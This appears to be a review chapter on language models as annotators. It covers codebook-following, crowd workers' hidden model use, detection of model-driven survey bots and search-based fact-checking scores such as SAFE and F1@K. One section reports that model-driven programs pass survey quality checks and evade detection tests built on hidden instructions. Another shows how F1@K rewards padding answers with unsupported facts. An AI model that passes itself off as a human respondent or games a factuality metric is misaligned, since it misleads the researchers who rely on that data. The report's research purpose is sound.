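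The models seemed to rely more on the names of the categories than on their definitions. When the researchers swapped the names between definitions, accuracy fell. In another test, they added a rule that a category did not apply to any text mentioning an elephant, and the models often failed to follow it. Mistral 7B labelled a manifesto sentence calling for more spending on education as support for welfare, although the codebook explicitly excluded education from that category. The researchers also checked a sample of Mistral's answers by hand. They blamed the reference label in 4% to 10% of cases and the model's misreading in 26% to 50%.

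Training Mistral 7B on labelled examples raised its F1 on the Pakistani reports from 0.53 to 0.82. But Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, found that this kind of training does not reliably teach a model to follow definitions. They moved each definition in a codebook to a different label and checked whether the model followed the new pairing or the old one. On the protest reports, Mistral 7B followed the new pairing 11% of the time and the old one 56% of the time. After further training, it followed the new pairing less often and the old one more often. A researcher who trains a model this way and then revises the codebook may keep getting labels that fit the old version.

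Swapping the category names is an extreme test. People might also make mistakes if they had to follow a codebook that labelled every riot an assassination, but neither study tested this on people.

### Unusual definitions and current models

Those were small models from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones do much better. In the study by Nakamura and colleagues described in the previous section, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 matched the original labels for reports of political violence in Pakistan more closely than the three doctoral students did.

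In *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts*, Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 27B label the same texts under researchers' competing definitions of a concept, and again under paraphrases of a single definition. If a model uses its own idea of a protest instead of the codebook's, changing the definition should change few more labels than paraphrasing it does. For protests, a new definition changed 40% to 47% of the labels, and a paraphrase changed 6% to 12%. New definitions also changed more labels than paraphrases did for the other five concepts, which included terrorism and fake news.

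In one text, about a dozen people demonstrated outside a high school. All three models labelled this a protest under a definition that required at least three participants, but not under one that required at least 50. Each model's output gave the minimum of 50 as the reason.

The study did not measure accuracy, but one comparison reveals some errors. The researchers used two definitions of assassination that were identical except that one required the target to die. Any text that meets this stricter definition also meets the looser one. But of the texts the models accepted under the stricter definition, they accepted only 90% to 96% under the looser one. In the other 4% to 10%, at least one of the two labels did not fit its definition.

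Sending a model many texts at once can also cause failures. Claude Sonnet 5 received up to 50 texts at a time, and on the fake-news task it often gave every text in a batch the same label. When the researchers sent one batch again with the same prompt, all 50 labels changed. Some of the definitions also required facts about the news outlet, which the single-sentence texts did not include, so a careful person could not have applied those definitions either.

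A detailed codebook helps current models with technical concepts too. In *Much Ado about Prompting*, Çelebi and Penczynski (2026) gave models, including GPT 5.4, three codebooks that economists had written for human annotators. Two were for judging how many steps ahead a player in an experiment was thinking about the other players' reasoning. With the codebooks as prompts, the models agreed with the human labels on 82% to 88% of items. Detailed instructions helped most on the strategic reasoning tasks, though they sometimes made the smaller models worse. As in the Zurich study, the scores cover only items on which two human annotators had agreed.

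People may still have an advantage when a codebook is incomplete. Halterman and Keith point out that human annotators in a pilot round ask questions such as whether strikes count, and the researcher then has to decide. A model usually returns a plausible label without flagging the problem. Researchers can partly make up for this by letting the model answer that a text doesn't contain enough information. The models that Mamaev and colleagues tested gave this answer for between 9% and 63% of the protest texts, depending on the model and the definition.

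### Subjective labels

Researchers can write a complete codebook that settles whether a strike counts as a protest, but a codebook can't always settle whether a joke is offensive, because two people can understand the joke in the same way and react differently. A rule, for example that any text containing a slur is offensive, would create a correct answer. But if the aim is to learn how people react, their reactions are the data, and disagreement between them is part of the result.

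A majority vote hides disagreement between groups of annotators. Suppose 100 people read a joke about a religious minority, and it offends 16 of the 80 who don't belong to the minority (20%) and 14 of the 20 who do (70%). The majority label is "not offensive", by 70 votes to 30. If models are scored against that label, one that answers "offensive" gets no credit, although it agrees with most of the minority readers and has not misread the joke.

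A fairer test would be to have the model estimate what share of each group finds the joke offensive, and measure how far its estimates are from 20% and 70%. Running the model 100 times and counting its answers would not test the same thing, because there is no reason to expect random variation in its answers to match the differences between groups of people.

*Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (Hasan, Hasan and Sarkar, 2026) tested 17 models on 5,000 social media comments in Bangla. Three graduate students voted on whether each comment was offensive, harassment, violence, harmful, propaganda or not hateful. Most of the models had F1 scores between about 0.4 and 0.5, but several of them scored above 0.7 on Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance. Most likely, they could usually tell hateful comments from the neutral half of the data but confused the five hateful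 labels with one another.

Those labels overlap, and the researchers chose them partly for that reason. For example, a comment demanding that a man "be beaten with shoes" has the reference label "violence", but it is also offensive and harmful. When the researchers tested some of the models with fewer labels, F1 rose, and removing "offensive" helped the most. At least part of the poor performance therefore came from the codebook.

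The study scored the models against three students' votes, so the scores show how closely the models matched those students, not whether people in general are more accurate. The newest models in the study, such as o1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are also well behind current ones. The results are a reason to test a model before using it on Bangla, but they are little evidence of how today's models would perform.

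Hasan and colleagues also told each model to answer as a particular kind of annotator, for example a woman, and then as someone who was not a woman. GPT-3.5 Turbo changed its label for 22% of the comments, and DeepSeek R1 Distill 70B for 2%. The researchers treat every change as bias, which is reasonable if the codebook is supposed to produce the same label whoever applies it. But if women and men judge some of these comments differently, a model that imitates a woman accurately should sometimes change its label. Researchers would need labels from real women and men to tell bias from accurate imitation, and this test did not include any.

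*On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (2026), a study of nine models and five sets of toxic comments, found that the wording of the definition affected performance more than the choice of model did. Most of the errors that the models made without guidance remained after the researchers added a matching definition and examples. Some of these may be mistakes by the models, while others may be cases where the model and the dataset's annotators disagree about what counts as toxic. Scoring against a single label cannot distinguish between the two.

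## Are crowd workers a fair and independent comparison?

Crowd workers' accuracy depends on where researchers recruit them and how they screen them, so a model that beats one crowd may not beat another. Some workers also use language models to do the work. Researchers have good evidence of this for written answers but little for multiple-choice labels, which most comparisons of models and crowds rely on. Hidden use can make a model look better or worse than it is, depending on how researchers score it.

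### Crowd workers and students in the pronoun study

In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, Hartmann (2026) tested whether a model could do the work of a student assistant. Annotators read Reddit comments and decided whether "they" meant a group, nobody in particular ("every driver should check their tyres") or one specific person ("my dentist said they were moving"). A few comments made sense only with the rest of the thread. In one, the writer complained about being ignored by somebody who kept posting on social media, and only an earlier comment showed that "they" meant a single artist.

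Seven local students and 66 crowd workers from Prolific each labelled 48 comments. Of the crowd workers, 41 had listed "English language" among their skills. Hartmann's own labels served as the reference, and a colleague's labels matched them closely.

| Annotators | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Crowd workers who listed English as a skill | 68.5% |
| Other crowd workers | 69.0% |
| Local students | 80.8% |
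| Majority vote of the 41 English-skilled workers and the students | 86.2% |
| Kimi K3, the best model | 94.5% |
| The best student | 95.7% |

The students scored about 12 points higher than the crowd. There were too few students for this lead to be statistically significant, but it is consistent with how Hartmann recruited each group. He chose the students for their results in linguistics classes, and two of them had taken a course on gender and sexuality in English. The workers described their own skills, and those who claimed skill in English did no better than the rest. Hartmann suspects that they did not take "English language" to mean linguistics. Low pay is a less likely explanation, since the workers earned £15 an hour, which is high for Prolific. The students did earn about two-thirds more per label, however.

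Pooling workers' answers helped more than recruiting better workers. Kimi K3 was 26 points ahead of the average English-skilled worker but only about eight points ahead of the majority vote. Its score somewhat overstates its accuracy, because it was the best of more than 40 combinations of model and prompt scored on the same comments. The top student was likewise the best of 73 people, but no model scored above 89.9% on the 48 comments that this student labelled.

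### What does a usable label cost?

Hartmann paid the 41 workers $40.98 per 100 labels. He discarded the labels of 23 workers and divided the total payment by the number of labels from the other 18, which raised the cost to $93.33 per 100 usable labels. The students cost $68.75 per 100, so he concluded that they were cheaper per usable label.

That conclusion depends on the filter. Hartmann first removed everyone who scored below chance on the four comments that needed context, then kept only the more accurate half of the rest. The second step would discard half of any group, however good, so it doubles the cost. The final group had 20 people, which implies that only about eight of the original 48 failed the first step. If Hartmann had discarded only those eight, the workers' labels would have cost at most about $53 per 100, less than the students' labels.

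The filter also rejected five of the seven students, although they had the highest average accuracy of the three groups. Hartmann did not adjust the students' cost for these rejections. The calculation he used for the workers would give about $241.

| Cost per 100 labels | Crowd workers | Local students |
|---|---|---|
| All labels | $40.98 | $68.75 |
| Correct labels | $59.82 | $85.13 |
| Labels left after the filter | $93.33 | about $241 |

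The cost per correct label favours the crowd, but the price of an answer the researcher would use is a more useful figure. Nobody knows beforehand which labels are correct, so a researcher cannot buy only those. The 48 people's labels cost a little over $1,000 in total, or roughly $600 per 100 comments, for a majority vote with 86.2% accuracy. A smaller panel would have been cheaper and might have been almost as accurate.

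Hartmann reports only that the models cost far less than the people. He gives no figure because AI companies sell their services at a loss and because the price leaves out energy use and other environmental effects. A researcher on a budget still needs to know the price, including the work of writing the prompt, testing it and checking a sample of the labels as well as the fees. If the cost of using a crowd includes the discarded workers, the cost of finding Kimi K3 should also include the 40 or so combinations of model and prompt that did worse.

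Both selections also required reference labels, which take an expert's time. A fair comparison would count everything each method needs to reach a given accuracy on new texts, including failed attempts, repeated labels and the researchers' time.

### Model use in written answers

Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) made an early estimate of how many crowd workers use models, in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*. They paid workers on Mechanical Turk a dollar each to summarise abstracts from a medical journal, and received 46 summaries from 44 people. To detect model use, they trained a classifier on human-written summaries from a 2019 study and summaries by ChatGPT. In tests, it told the two apart 99% of the time. It attributed 21 of the 46 new summaries (46%) to a model, or 15 (33%) when the researchers required near-certainty.

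The researchers also checked the classifier against logs of workers' keystrokes. At the stricter setting, it classified all five summaries that workers had typed without pasting as human. It attributed to a model ten of the thirteen summaries that contained pasted text but had little in common with the original abstract. The estimate is still rough, because with so few summaries the true share could plausibly be between 20% and 61%. The researchers also chose the task because it was tedious for people and easy for a model, which gave workers a reason to use one.

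The same group found a similar share, about a third, among 168 workers on Prolific that July. In the second part of *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), they asked workers directly not to use a model and showed the abstract as an image, which workers could not copy as text. Together, these measures reduced estimated use from 27.6% to 15.9%. Strict checks, such as looking for text pasted from ChatGPT's web page, caught 31 workers, of whom only 11 said they had used it. In a later survey by Zhang and colleagues (2025), cited by Velutharambath and colleagues, 34% of Prolific participants said they had used models for open-ended questions. If participants under-reported their use in the same way, the true share was higher.

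The share of crowd workers who appear to use language models varies widely by platform. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran the same survey on two platforms in the summer of 2025, with about 50 people on each. They flagged anyone who copied at least ten words from the survey and pasted in at least ten from elsewhere, anyone who pasted at least once for every open-ended question, and anyone who reported using a model. They flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk, although everyone had an approval rating above 98%. Some Mechanical Turk participants who reported using a model may have been clicking at random, so the 83.7% probably includes careless workers as well as model users.

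### Can researchers screen out models?

Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built a program that uses a language model to complete whole surveys. It passed 99.8% of the quality checks he gave it, including logic puzzles and questions designed to trick a model into revealing abilities that few people have. This shows that such programs can pass quality checks, but not how many workers use them. In a reply that the journal rejected, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argued that Westwood and others overstate the danger and treat separate risks as one. One author of the reply works for Prolific and another has advised it.

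The best evidence on how common these programs are comes from Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They first gave 12 detection tests to 211 people in person and found that some regularly flagged real humans as programs. They kept five, including hidden instructions that only a program would read and an analysis of typing patterns. Only 2.4% of the people tested in person failed any of the five, compared with 6.0% on Prolific, 10.8% on CloudResearch Connect and 41.0% of Mechanical Turk workers hired through CloudResearch.

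An expert who knew all the tests built a program that escaped detection. The program cost $6.23 per survey and the survey paid $1, so such programs are probably rare for now. The tests may still miss a person who asks a chatbot for help and then fills in the answers.

Researchers often notice crowd workers using language models, but some are unsure how to prevent it. In the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues, which ran from August 2025 to March 2026, 44 of the 100 researchers who had collected free text from crowds said they had observed model use. This figure doesn't measure how many workers use models, and researchers worried about the problem may have been more likely to respond. Forty-one of the 44 had expected model use, and 31 had taken precautions. About two-thirds of those 31 warned workers not to use models, slightly fewer added attention checks, and a third blocked copying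 and pasting. Of the ten who had expected model use but taken no precautions, half did not know what to do.

Each precaution has weaknesses. Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2026) point out in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* that models can now read images, so showing the text as a screenshot no longer stops them. When Xu and Malkin blocked copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, at least 27.5% of participants may still have used a model, and 29.4% gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policy. Speed is also unreliable. Nearly two-thirds of the 44 researchers had treated unusually fast answers as a sign of model use, but the participants Xu and Malkin suspected tended to take longer than the others. That difference was not statistically significant.

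### Multiple-choice labels

Most of these methods are little help with labels, because a worker who picks "relevant" from a menu writes nothing that a classifier could analyse and has no reason to paste anything into the survey. A worker who asks a chatbot about a tweet and clicks on its answer may look just like one who chose the label without help.

Xu and Malkin's survey included a multiple-choice question that tested whether people had read a paragraph. Of the suspected model users, 67.4% answered correctly, compared with 90.9% of the others. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all answered the question correctly, so many of the suspected users probably did not use a model for it. Xu and Malkin think some may have used one for the written answers and then clicked through the rest without paying attention, but they do not know how many.

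Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, simulated copying by replacing some crowd workers' ratings of toxic comments and chatbot answers with a model's. Other simulated cheats chose labels at random or nearly always gave the most common one. Standard ways of spotting bad workers, including the Dawid-Skene method described earlier, became less effective as more workers copied the model. Those methods rate workers as more reliable when they agree with others, and workers who copy the same model mostly agree with one another.

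In their alternative, the researcher also labels the texts with a model. Workers earn credit when they agree with one another in ways that the model's labels do not explain, for example when two people notice sarcasm that the model misses. On the chatbot answers, this method ranked a real worker above a simulated cheat about 85% of the time, compared with 65% to 70% for the other methods. It should work less well as models improve, because an honest worker's labels will then look more like a model's. The study does not estimate how many real workers copy labels.

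### How would hidden model use distort a comparison?

Suppose nine workers answer yes/no questions and each is right 70% of the time. The model under test is right 90% of the time, and all errors are independent. Now suppose three of the nine secretly copy the model's answers.

| | Nobody copies | Three of nine copy |
|---|---|---|
| Average worker's accuracy | 70% | 77% |
| Majority vote's accuracy | 90% | 93% |
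| Model's true accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Model's score against the majority vote | 82% | 95% |

If some workers copy the model's answers and researchers score both against correct labels from another source, the copying shrinks the model's lead over individual workers from 20 points to 13. The crowd even appears more accurate than the model when researchers use the workers' majority vote.

The distortion is worse when the majority vote is the reference. With no copying, errors in the majority vote pull the model's score down to 82%. With three copiers, the score rises to 95%, above the model's true accuracy, because the majority repeats many of the model's mistakes. When the model is wrong, the three copiers form a majority if at least two of the other six workers make the same mistake, which happens 58% of the time. If none of the nine workers copied, the majority would be wrong only 10%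 of the time.

Careless clicking, unlike copying, increases the model's lead over individual workers. If the three workers guessed instead of copying, the average worker's accuracy would fall to 63% and the model's lead would grow to 27 points. The same crowd may include both copying and guessing, so researchers cannot correct a result without knowing how common each is.

In the Zurich study, which hired its crowd on Mechanical Turk, the reference labels came from trained annotators. Workers who copied answers from a language model would therefore have made ChatGPT's lead look smaller, while workers who clicked carelessly would have made it look larger. Nakamura and colleagues recruited their crowd through CloudResearch Connect. Two workers picked at random were 14 percentage points more likely to disagree on the texts that divided the models, and 10 points more likely to disagree on the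 texts that divided the students. If all the workers had guessed, they would have disagreed equally often on every text, so at least some were responding to what they read. But the pattern does not rule out copying, because workers who used different models would also disagree more on the texts that divide models.

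## How does a model with a search engine check a long answer?

Most of the labels discussed so far apply to a tweet, a sentence or a short comment. A chatbot's answer can run to several hundred words, so a checker splits it into atomic facts and judges each one separately. FActScore, from 2023, checked the facts against Wikipedia. SAFE, from 2024, used Google Search instead, and several later systems were designed to address SAFE's weaknesses.

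### Splitting an answer into facts

A single verdict of "right" or "wrong" gives little information about a long answer. In *FACTSCORE*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) found that ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 facts on average, and that 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. If a text counts as right only when everything in it is right, a biography with one wrong date scores zero, the same as one that is almost entirely invented. Adding a middle label such as "partly supported" helps little, because annotators may disagree about what it covers.

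FActScore reports factual precision, the percentage of an answer's atomic facts that a chosen source supports. A model's score is its average precision across the answers it gives, so questions it declines don't count. The method assumes that nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a fact, that the source does not contradict itself, and that all facts matter equally. Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia because they roughly meet the first two conditions. The third is harder to defend, because a biography that gets 29 minor details right but invents a criminal conviction would score 97%.

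The researchers first had people do the checking. Three systems wrote biographies of 183 people. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, proposed a list of atomic facts for each biography, one group of freelancers corrected the list, and another looked up each fact in Wikipedia. InstructGPT's biographies scored 42.5%, ChatGPT's 58.3%, and those of PerplexityAI, which has a search engine, 71.5%.

Each biography cost $4 to check, so the team also built an automatic version. The program retrieves five Wikipedia passages for each fact and gives them to a language model, followed by the fact and the question "True or False?" (Lage and Ostermann, 2025, *OpenFActScore*). With the best checking method for each system, the program's average scores came within two points of the human ones.

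An average can be accurate even when many individual verdicts are wrong, because wrong approvals and wrong rejections cancel out. ChatGPT judged single facts better than a small Llama model combined with a second method. But most of ChatGPT's mistakes were wrong approvals, so its average scores were further from the human ones on two of the three systems.

The choice of checking model can change the score greatly. When Lage and Ostermann had four open models check the same ChatGPT biographies, the scores ranged from 49.7% to 78.4%, compared with 58.3% when people checked them. Comparisons between chatbots are more stable. The researchers' preferred setup gave ten chatbots lower scores than the original program had, but the two sets of scores correlated above 0.99.

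### From one sentence to a verdict

FActScore compares a biography with one Wikipedia page, which may leave out true facts. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) give an example in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*. A biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty correctly stated that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*, but FActScore counted the statement as unsupported because only the film's page mentions it.

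SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator) can use any page that Google finds. According to the news site The Decoder, its developers used it to compare 13 language models on LongFact, a set of 2,280 questions that GPT-4 wrote on 38 topics. SAFE used GPT-3.5 to check the answers.

One biography that Zhao and colleagues checked was of the Brazilian actor Jonathan Haagensen. It mentioned his role in *City of God*, and the next sentence said that "the film" had received four Academy Award nominations. The table shows that claim at each of SAFE's five steps.

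| Step | What SAFE does | The claim about the film |
|---|---|---|
| Split | Breaks each sentence into atomic facts | "The film was nominated for four Academy Awards" |
| Rewrite | Makes each fact understandable on its own | "The film 'City of God' was nominated for four Academy Awards" |
| Filter | Drops facts that are irrelevant to the question | Kept |
| Search | Writes a Google query and reads the results, five times over | A snippet with "75 wins & 50 nominations" comes up repeatedly |
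| Decide | Labels the fact as supported or not supported | Not supported, although it is true |

The rewriting step matters more for SAFE than for FActScore. A reader with Haagensen's Wikipedia page open can work out which film "the film" refers to, but a search query containing only the split fact doesn't identify the film.

SAFE searches several times so that later queries can fill gaps left by earlier ones. *FactBench* (2024) instructs a similar checker to look for information missing from the results so far. In the *City of God* case, the extra searches mostly returned the same text. That text gave the film's total nominations from all awards, 50, directly before the words "Academy Awards, USA". SAFE mistook 50 for the number of Academy Award nominations and rejected the correct number, four.

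After repeating this for every fact, SAFE reports how many were supported, not supported and irrelevant, as *PASS-FC* (2025) summarises it.

### The F1@K score

Factual precision is easy to exploit. As Huang and Chen (2024), in *FACTALIGN*, point out, a model could score very well by stating only the one fact it is surest of. SAFE's developers therefore combined precision with recall, which normally means the share of all the relevant facts that an answer includes. Nobody has a complete list of the relevant facts for most open questions, so their score, F1@K, uses a target number of facts, K:

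precision = S ÷ (S + N)

recall = S ÷ K, or 1 if S is larger than K

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

S is the number of supported facts and N is the number of unsupported ones. Irrelevant facts do not count, and an answer with no supported facts scores 0. The table compares three hypothetical answers, with K set to 64.

| Answer | S | N | Precision | Recall | F1@K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
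| One safe fact | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.016 | 0.03 |
| Ordinary answer | 40 | 10 | 0.80 | 0.625 | 0.70 |
| Padded answer | 64 | 46 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.74 |

F1@K penalises the one-fact answer, as its developers intended, but it also rewards padding. The padded answer scores higher than the ordinary one, even though 36 of the 60 facts it adds are unsupported. When S is below K, the formula simplifies to 2S ÷ (S + N + K), so adding a fact raises the score, on average, if the chance that the evidence supports it is more than half the current score. For the ordinary answer, that threshold is 35%.

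*VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) used F1@K to compare 16 models. One version of GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 43.5 out of 100 and another 56.0. The researchers attribute the gap to length, since the first wrote about nine sentences per answer and the second about sixteen. Precision alone favours short answers. When Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for biographies of different lengths, precision fell from 94.5% at about 100 words to 90.5% at about 500. Their experiments suggest that this is mostly because the model runs out of facts it can state reliably.

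The choice of K therefore affects which models do best. Song and colleagues set it to the median number of facts in all the models' answers to a given kind of question, which was 11 for everyday chatbot conversations and 32 for LongFact. Adding wordier models to the comparison can raise K and lower the other models' scores, even though their answers have not changed. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), which uses Song and colleagues' method with GPT-5 as the checker, instead sets K to the median number of supported facts, which gives a lower target whenever some facts lack support.

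Researchers have also changed the formula, so "F1@K" can mean different things in different studies. Huang and Chen count every fact towards recall, whether or not the evidence supports it. The ordinary answer in the table would then have a recall of 50 ÷ 64, or 0.78, and a score of 0.79 instead of 0.70.

K also doesn't account for which facts an answer contains. In *VERIFACT*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3.1 70B why English is not the official language of the United States. The model correctly answered that no federal law makes it official, but did not explain why. The answer's precision was 100%, but it covered only 34% of the reference facts the researchers had compiled for the question.

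Their test has such a list for each of 1,096 questions. The lists contain checked facts from popular Reddit answers or from the answers of four language models. This method is closer to measuring true recall than using a fixed K. However, the four models that supplied reference facts were also among the twelve tested, and the researchers acknowledge that this may have inflated those models' scores.

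### Bad splits and lost context

The verdicts can be no better than the list of facts, and SAFE's lists have several faults. Song and colleagues found that SAFE split one description of Longwood House, Napoleon's residence on Saint Helena, into four overlapping claims: that it is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best such museums, and that it is one of the best in the world. One phrase then counts four times in the score. SAFE also extracted claims that nobody could look up, such as "My grandpa assembled a TV", and trivial ones, such as "3.2 is a number".

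SAFE's relevance filter doesn't reliably fix this. Song and colleagues ran it on 211 claims from five texts. It removed 11% of the claims, but 58% of those were relevant. For example, in an answer to a question about especially beautiful castles, it dropped the construction dates of Castello Maniace in Sicily as irrelevant.

Decisions about relevance can change a score considerably. The published FActScore percentages count irrelevant facts as unsupported. Leaving those facts out, as SAFE does, would raise PerplexityAI's score from 71.5% to about 85%.

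Song and colleagues' own checker, VeriScore, extracts only verifiable claims, so it needs no filter. A verifiable claim describes one event or state with the details needed to look it up, which excludes advice, opinions and fiction. The model works through an answer one sentence at a time, but it also reads up to three sentences before and one after, so it can replace "the film" with the title as it extracts the claim, without a separate rewriting step. VeriScore then uses the claim as its only search query and reads up to ten results.

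Three raters compared the lists of claims extracted by SAFE and VeriScore, and preferred VeriScore's in 93% of their judgements. The raters were told to choose the list with the most verifiable and least unverifiable content, which is what VeriScore is designed to produce. To save time and money, the researchers left out SAFE's filter, which might have removed some of the useless claims. The result shows that VeriScore extracts cleaner lists, but not that its final scores are more accurate.

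Splitting can also change what a claim means. From one answer about gold, SAFE extracted the claim that the price could drop by 20% to 50% or more, but left out the condition that demand for gold jewellery disappeared. Liu and colleagues examined 451 facts extracted by SAFE and found that about 13% were incomplete. Half of those had lost a condition like this one, and over a third contained an ambiguous reference.

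SAFE also missed an average of about one link between facts per answer. If an answer gets two events right but wrongly claims that one caused the other, a checker that looks up only the events will find no error. In *DnDScore*, Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze describe a tension between splitting, which isolates a fact from its context, and rewriting, which adds information from that context back in.

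VeriFact, a system by Liu and colleagues, adds a repair stage after SAFE's step of splitting an answer into facts. Three language models look for incomplete facts and missing links, and a model then rewrites the incomplete facts and adds the links. To test whether such repairs matter, the researchers had people correct the incomplete facts and then checked them again. The verdict changed for 24.9% of these facts. Far fewer were supported and more were contradicted, so the lost context had made the answers look more accurate than they were.

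On a set of answers chosen because SAFE had trouble with them, 56.7% of SAFE's facts were incomplete, compared with 22.5% of VeriFact's. GPT-4o counted the incomplete facts and was also one of the three models in VeriFact, which may have helped VeriFact's score. This probably doesn't explain most of the improvement, because the share was still only 26.3% for a version of VeriFact without GPT-4o.

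### Misleading and missing evidence

Even a complete, well-written claim can get the wrong verdict if the search results are poor. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a claim that the Argentine actor Antonio Gasalla has appeared in numerous plays. His Wikipedia page describes his stage work over several paragraphs, but none of the short snippets that SAFE received included a direct statement of the claim, so SAFE labelled it as not supported. Some snippets ended with a notice such as "Missing: career plays", which means only that a page lacks some of the search words. The researchers think these notices made the mistake more likely.

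"Not supported" can mean that the evidence contradicts a claim or that the search did not settle the question. Song and colleagues had people judge 320 claims from models' answers against search results.

| Verdict | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 176 | 55% |
| Contradicted | 9 | 3% |
| Inconclusive | 135 | 42% |

Only nine of the 144 claims without support, or about 6%, were contradicted. One typical unsupported claim, from another set of answers, was that Japanese people saw stuffed tigers before the Meiji era, which began in 1868. No search result mentioned both the tigers and the era, and the researchers could not find evidence either way. Because contradicted claims were rare, VeriScore puts both kinds into one "unsupported" category. If VeriScore gives an answer a precision of 55%, the other 45% of its claims are unsupported but not necessarily false.

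Missing evidence probably lowers the scores of answers about obscure subjects. In the FActScore study, ChatGPT's precision fell from 80% to 16% as the people in the biographies became less well known. ChatGPT may know less about obscure people, but their Wikipedia pages may also leave out more true facts. Specialised claims have a similar problem if the evidence is in journal articles that a search snippet doesn't show.

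Zhao and colleagues designed their checker, BAFE, to reduce false rejections. It first compares each fact with a Wikipedia page and accepts the facts that the page supports. It rewrites each remaining fact so that it makes sense on its own, then runs one Google search for it. The program removes notices about missing search words, and the checking model reads the titles and snippets of the top five results. A fact that fails both checks counts as an error.

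BAFE got both examples right. Gasalla's Wikipedia page had the information about his plays. For *City of God*, BAFE's single search also returned the misleading "50 nominations" snippet, along with one from the film's Wikipedia page that gave the correct number. SAFE had seen only the top three results of each search, without their titles.

BAFE took about 7 minutes and cost 7 cents to check an answer, compared with 29 minutes and 49 cents for SAFE, and its verdicts agreed with people's more often. However, BAFE only gives rejected facts a second check, so if the model wrongly accepts a fact at the Wikipedia stage, no later step can correct it.

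*PASS-FC* notes that Google's results can change over time, so any checker that uses live search may also give different verdicts on different days. Liu and colleagues saved the web pages for their test questions so that other researchers can check answers against the same evidence.

### Faster checking and false approvals

VeriScore is simpler than SAFE but still slow. *VERIFASTSCORE* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports that an average answer has 14 sentences and 23 claims. VeriScore needs 14 model calls to extract the claims, then 23 searches and 23 more model calls to check them, which takes about 100 seconds. That is impractical for developers who want to score many thousands of answers.

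VeriFastScore does the extraction and checking in a single model call. It searches Google for each sentence of the answer, puts all the snippets into one prompt with the full answer, and has the model return a list of claims with a verdict on each. GPT-4o did this badly when given only a few examples, and it found no claims in about 29% of cases. The researchers therefore trained a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on lists of claims and verdicts that VeriScore had produced.

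The new system was 6.6 times faster than VeriScore. Its scores had a correlation of 0.80 with VeriScore's for individual answers and 0.94 for models' average scores, so it is better suited to ranking models than to judging a single answer. These correlations measure agreement with VeriScore, whose mistakes were part of the training data.

Rajendhran checked 401 of VeriFastScore's claims by hand. None was invented, but 8.5% had the wrong verdict given the evidence. VeriFastScore marked about 26 unsupported claims as supported and about eight supported claims as unsupported, which raised the overall share of supported claims by about 4.5 percentage points. This estimate is rough because only one person checked the claims, and they came from only 21 answers.

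Many of the false approvals happened when a snippet matched part of a claim or covered a similar subject from another time or place. VeriFastScore's design may make this more likely, because its model gets about 186 snippets for the whole answer, and for any given claim, most of them concern other claims. VeriScore instead checks each claim against the results of a search for that claim.

The system also left out claims in 29% of the answers. In half of these cases, it extracted claims only from the last few sentences, so an error near the beginning would not affect the answer's precision.

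## Did the model with a search engine beat human fact-checkers?

In 2024, SAFE's developers reported that it was right more often than people who had checked the same facts, at about a twentieth of the cost. By their standard, its lead was about 16 percentage points. But the people could use only Wikipedia, while SAFE could search the whole web. In a later study that let people search the web too, SAFE's labels matched theirs less often than their labels matched one another's.

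### The 2024 result

The Decoder reports that SAFE's developers had it relabel 16,011 atomic facts that people had labelled for an earlier dataset. SAFE gave the same label as the people for 72% of the facts. The researchers then randomly selected 100 of the roughly 4,500 disagreements and used full internet access to decide who was right. They judged SAFE right in 76 cases and the people right in 19. Presumably neither was right in the other five, which is possible because a fact could be labelled supported, not supported or irrelevant. SAFE cost 19 cents per answer, compared with $4 for the human labels.

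Where the two labels match, SAFE and the people are either both right or both wrong, so those facts cannot put one ahead of the other. Only the other 28% can. Many accounts of the study give just the figure of 76. If people had been right in all of the other 24 cases, SAFE's lead would be

0.28 × (0.76 − 0.24) = 0.15, or 15 percentage points.

With the 19 cases that The Decoder reports, it is 0.28 × (0.76 − 0.19), or 16 points.

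This calculation gives the difference in accuracy between SAFE and the human fact-checkers, but not the accuracy of either. Working that out would also require knowing how many of the labels they agreed on were correct, and the sample included only disagreements.

| Shared labels that are right | SAFE's accuracy | People's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 93% | 77% |
| 90% | 86% | 70% |
| 80% | 79% | 63% |

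The first row is an upper limit, though the true figures may not be far below it, because facts on which a model and a person agree are probably easier than the rest. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) makes this point about a similar review, but that study did not check the agreed cases either.

SAFE's 72% agreement with human annotators does not show that it outperformed them, because a program that copied every human label would reach 100% agreement without being any more accurate. Later papers sometimes treat the 72% as part of SAFE's victory. *MAD-Fact* (2025), for example, describes SAFE as outperforming human annotators by reaching 72% agreement and winning 76% of the sampled disagreements.

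### Could chance or the judges explain the lead?

A different sample of 100 disagreements would have given a somewhat different result. With a 95% margin of error, SAFE's lead is between about 12 and 20 points, so chance is not a plausible explanation for it.

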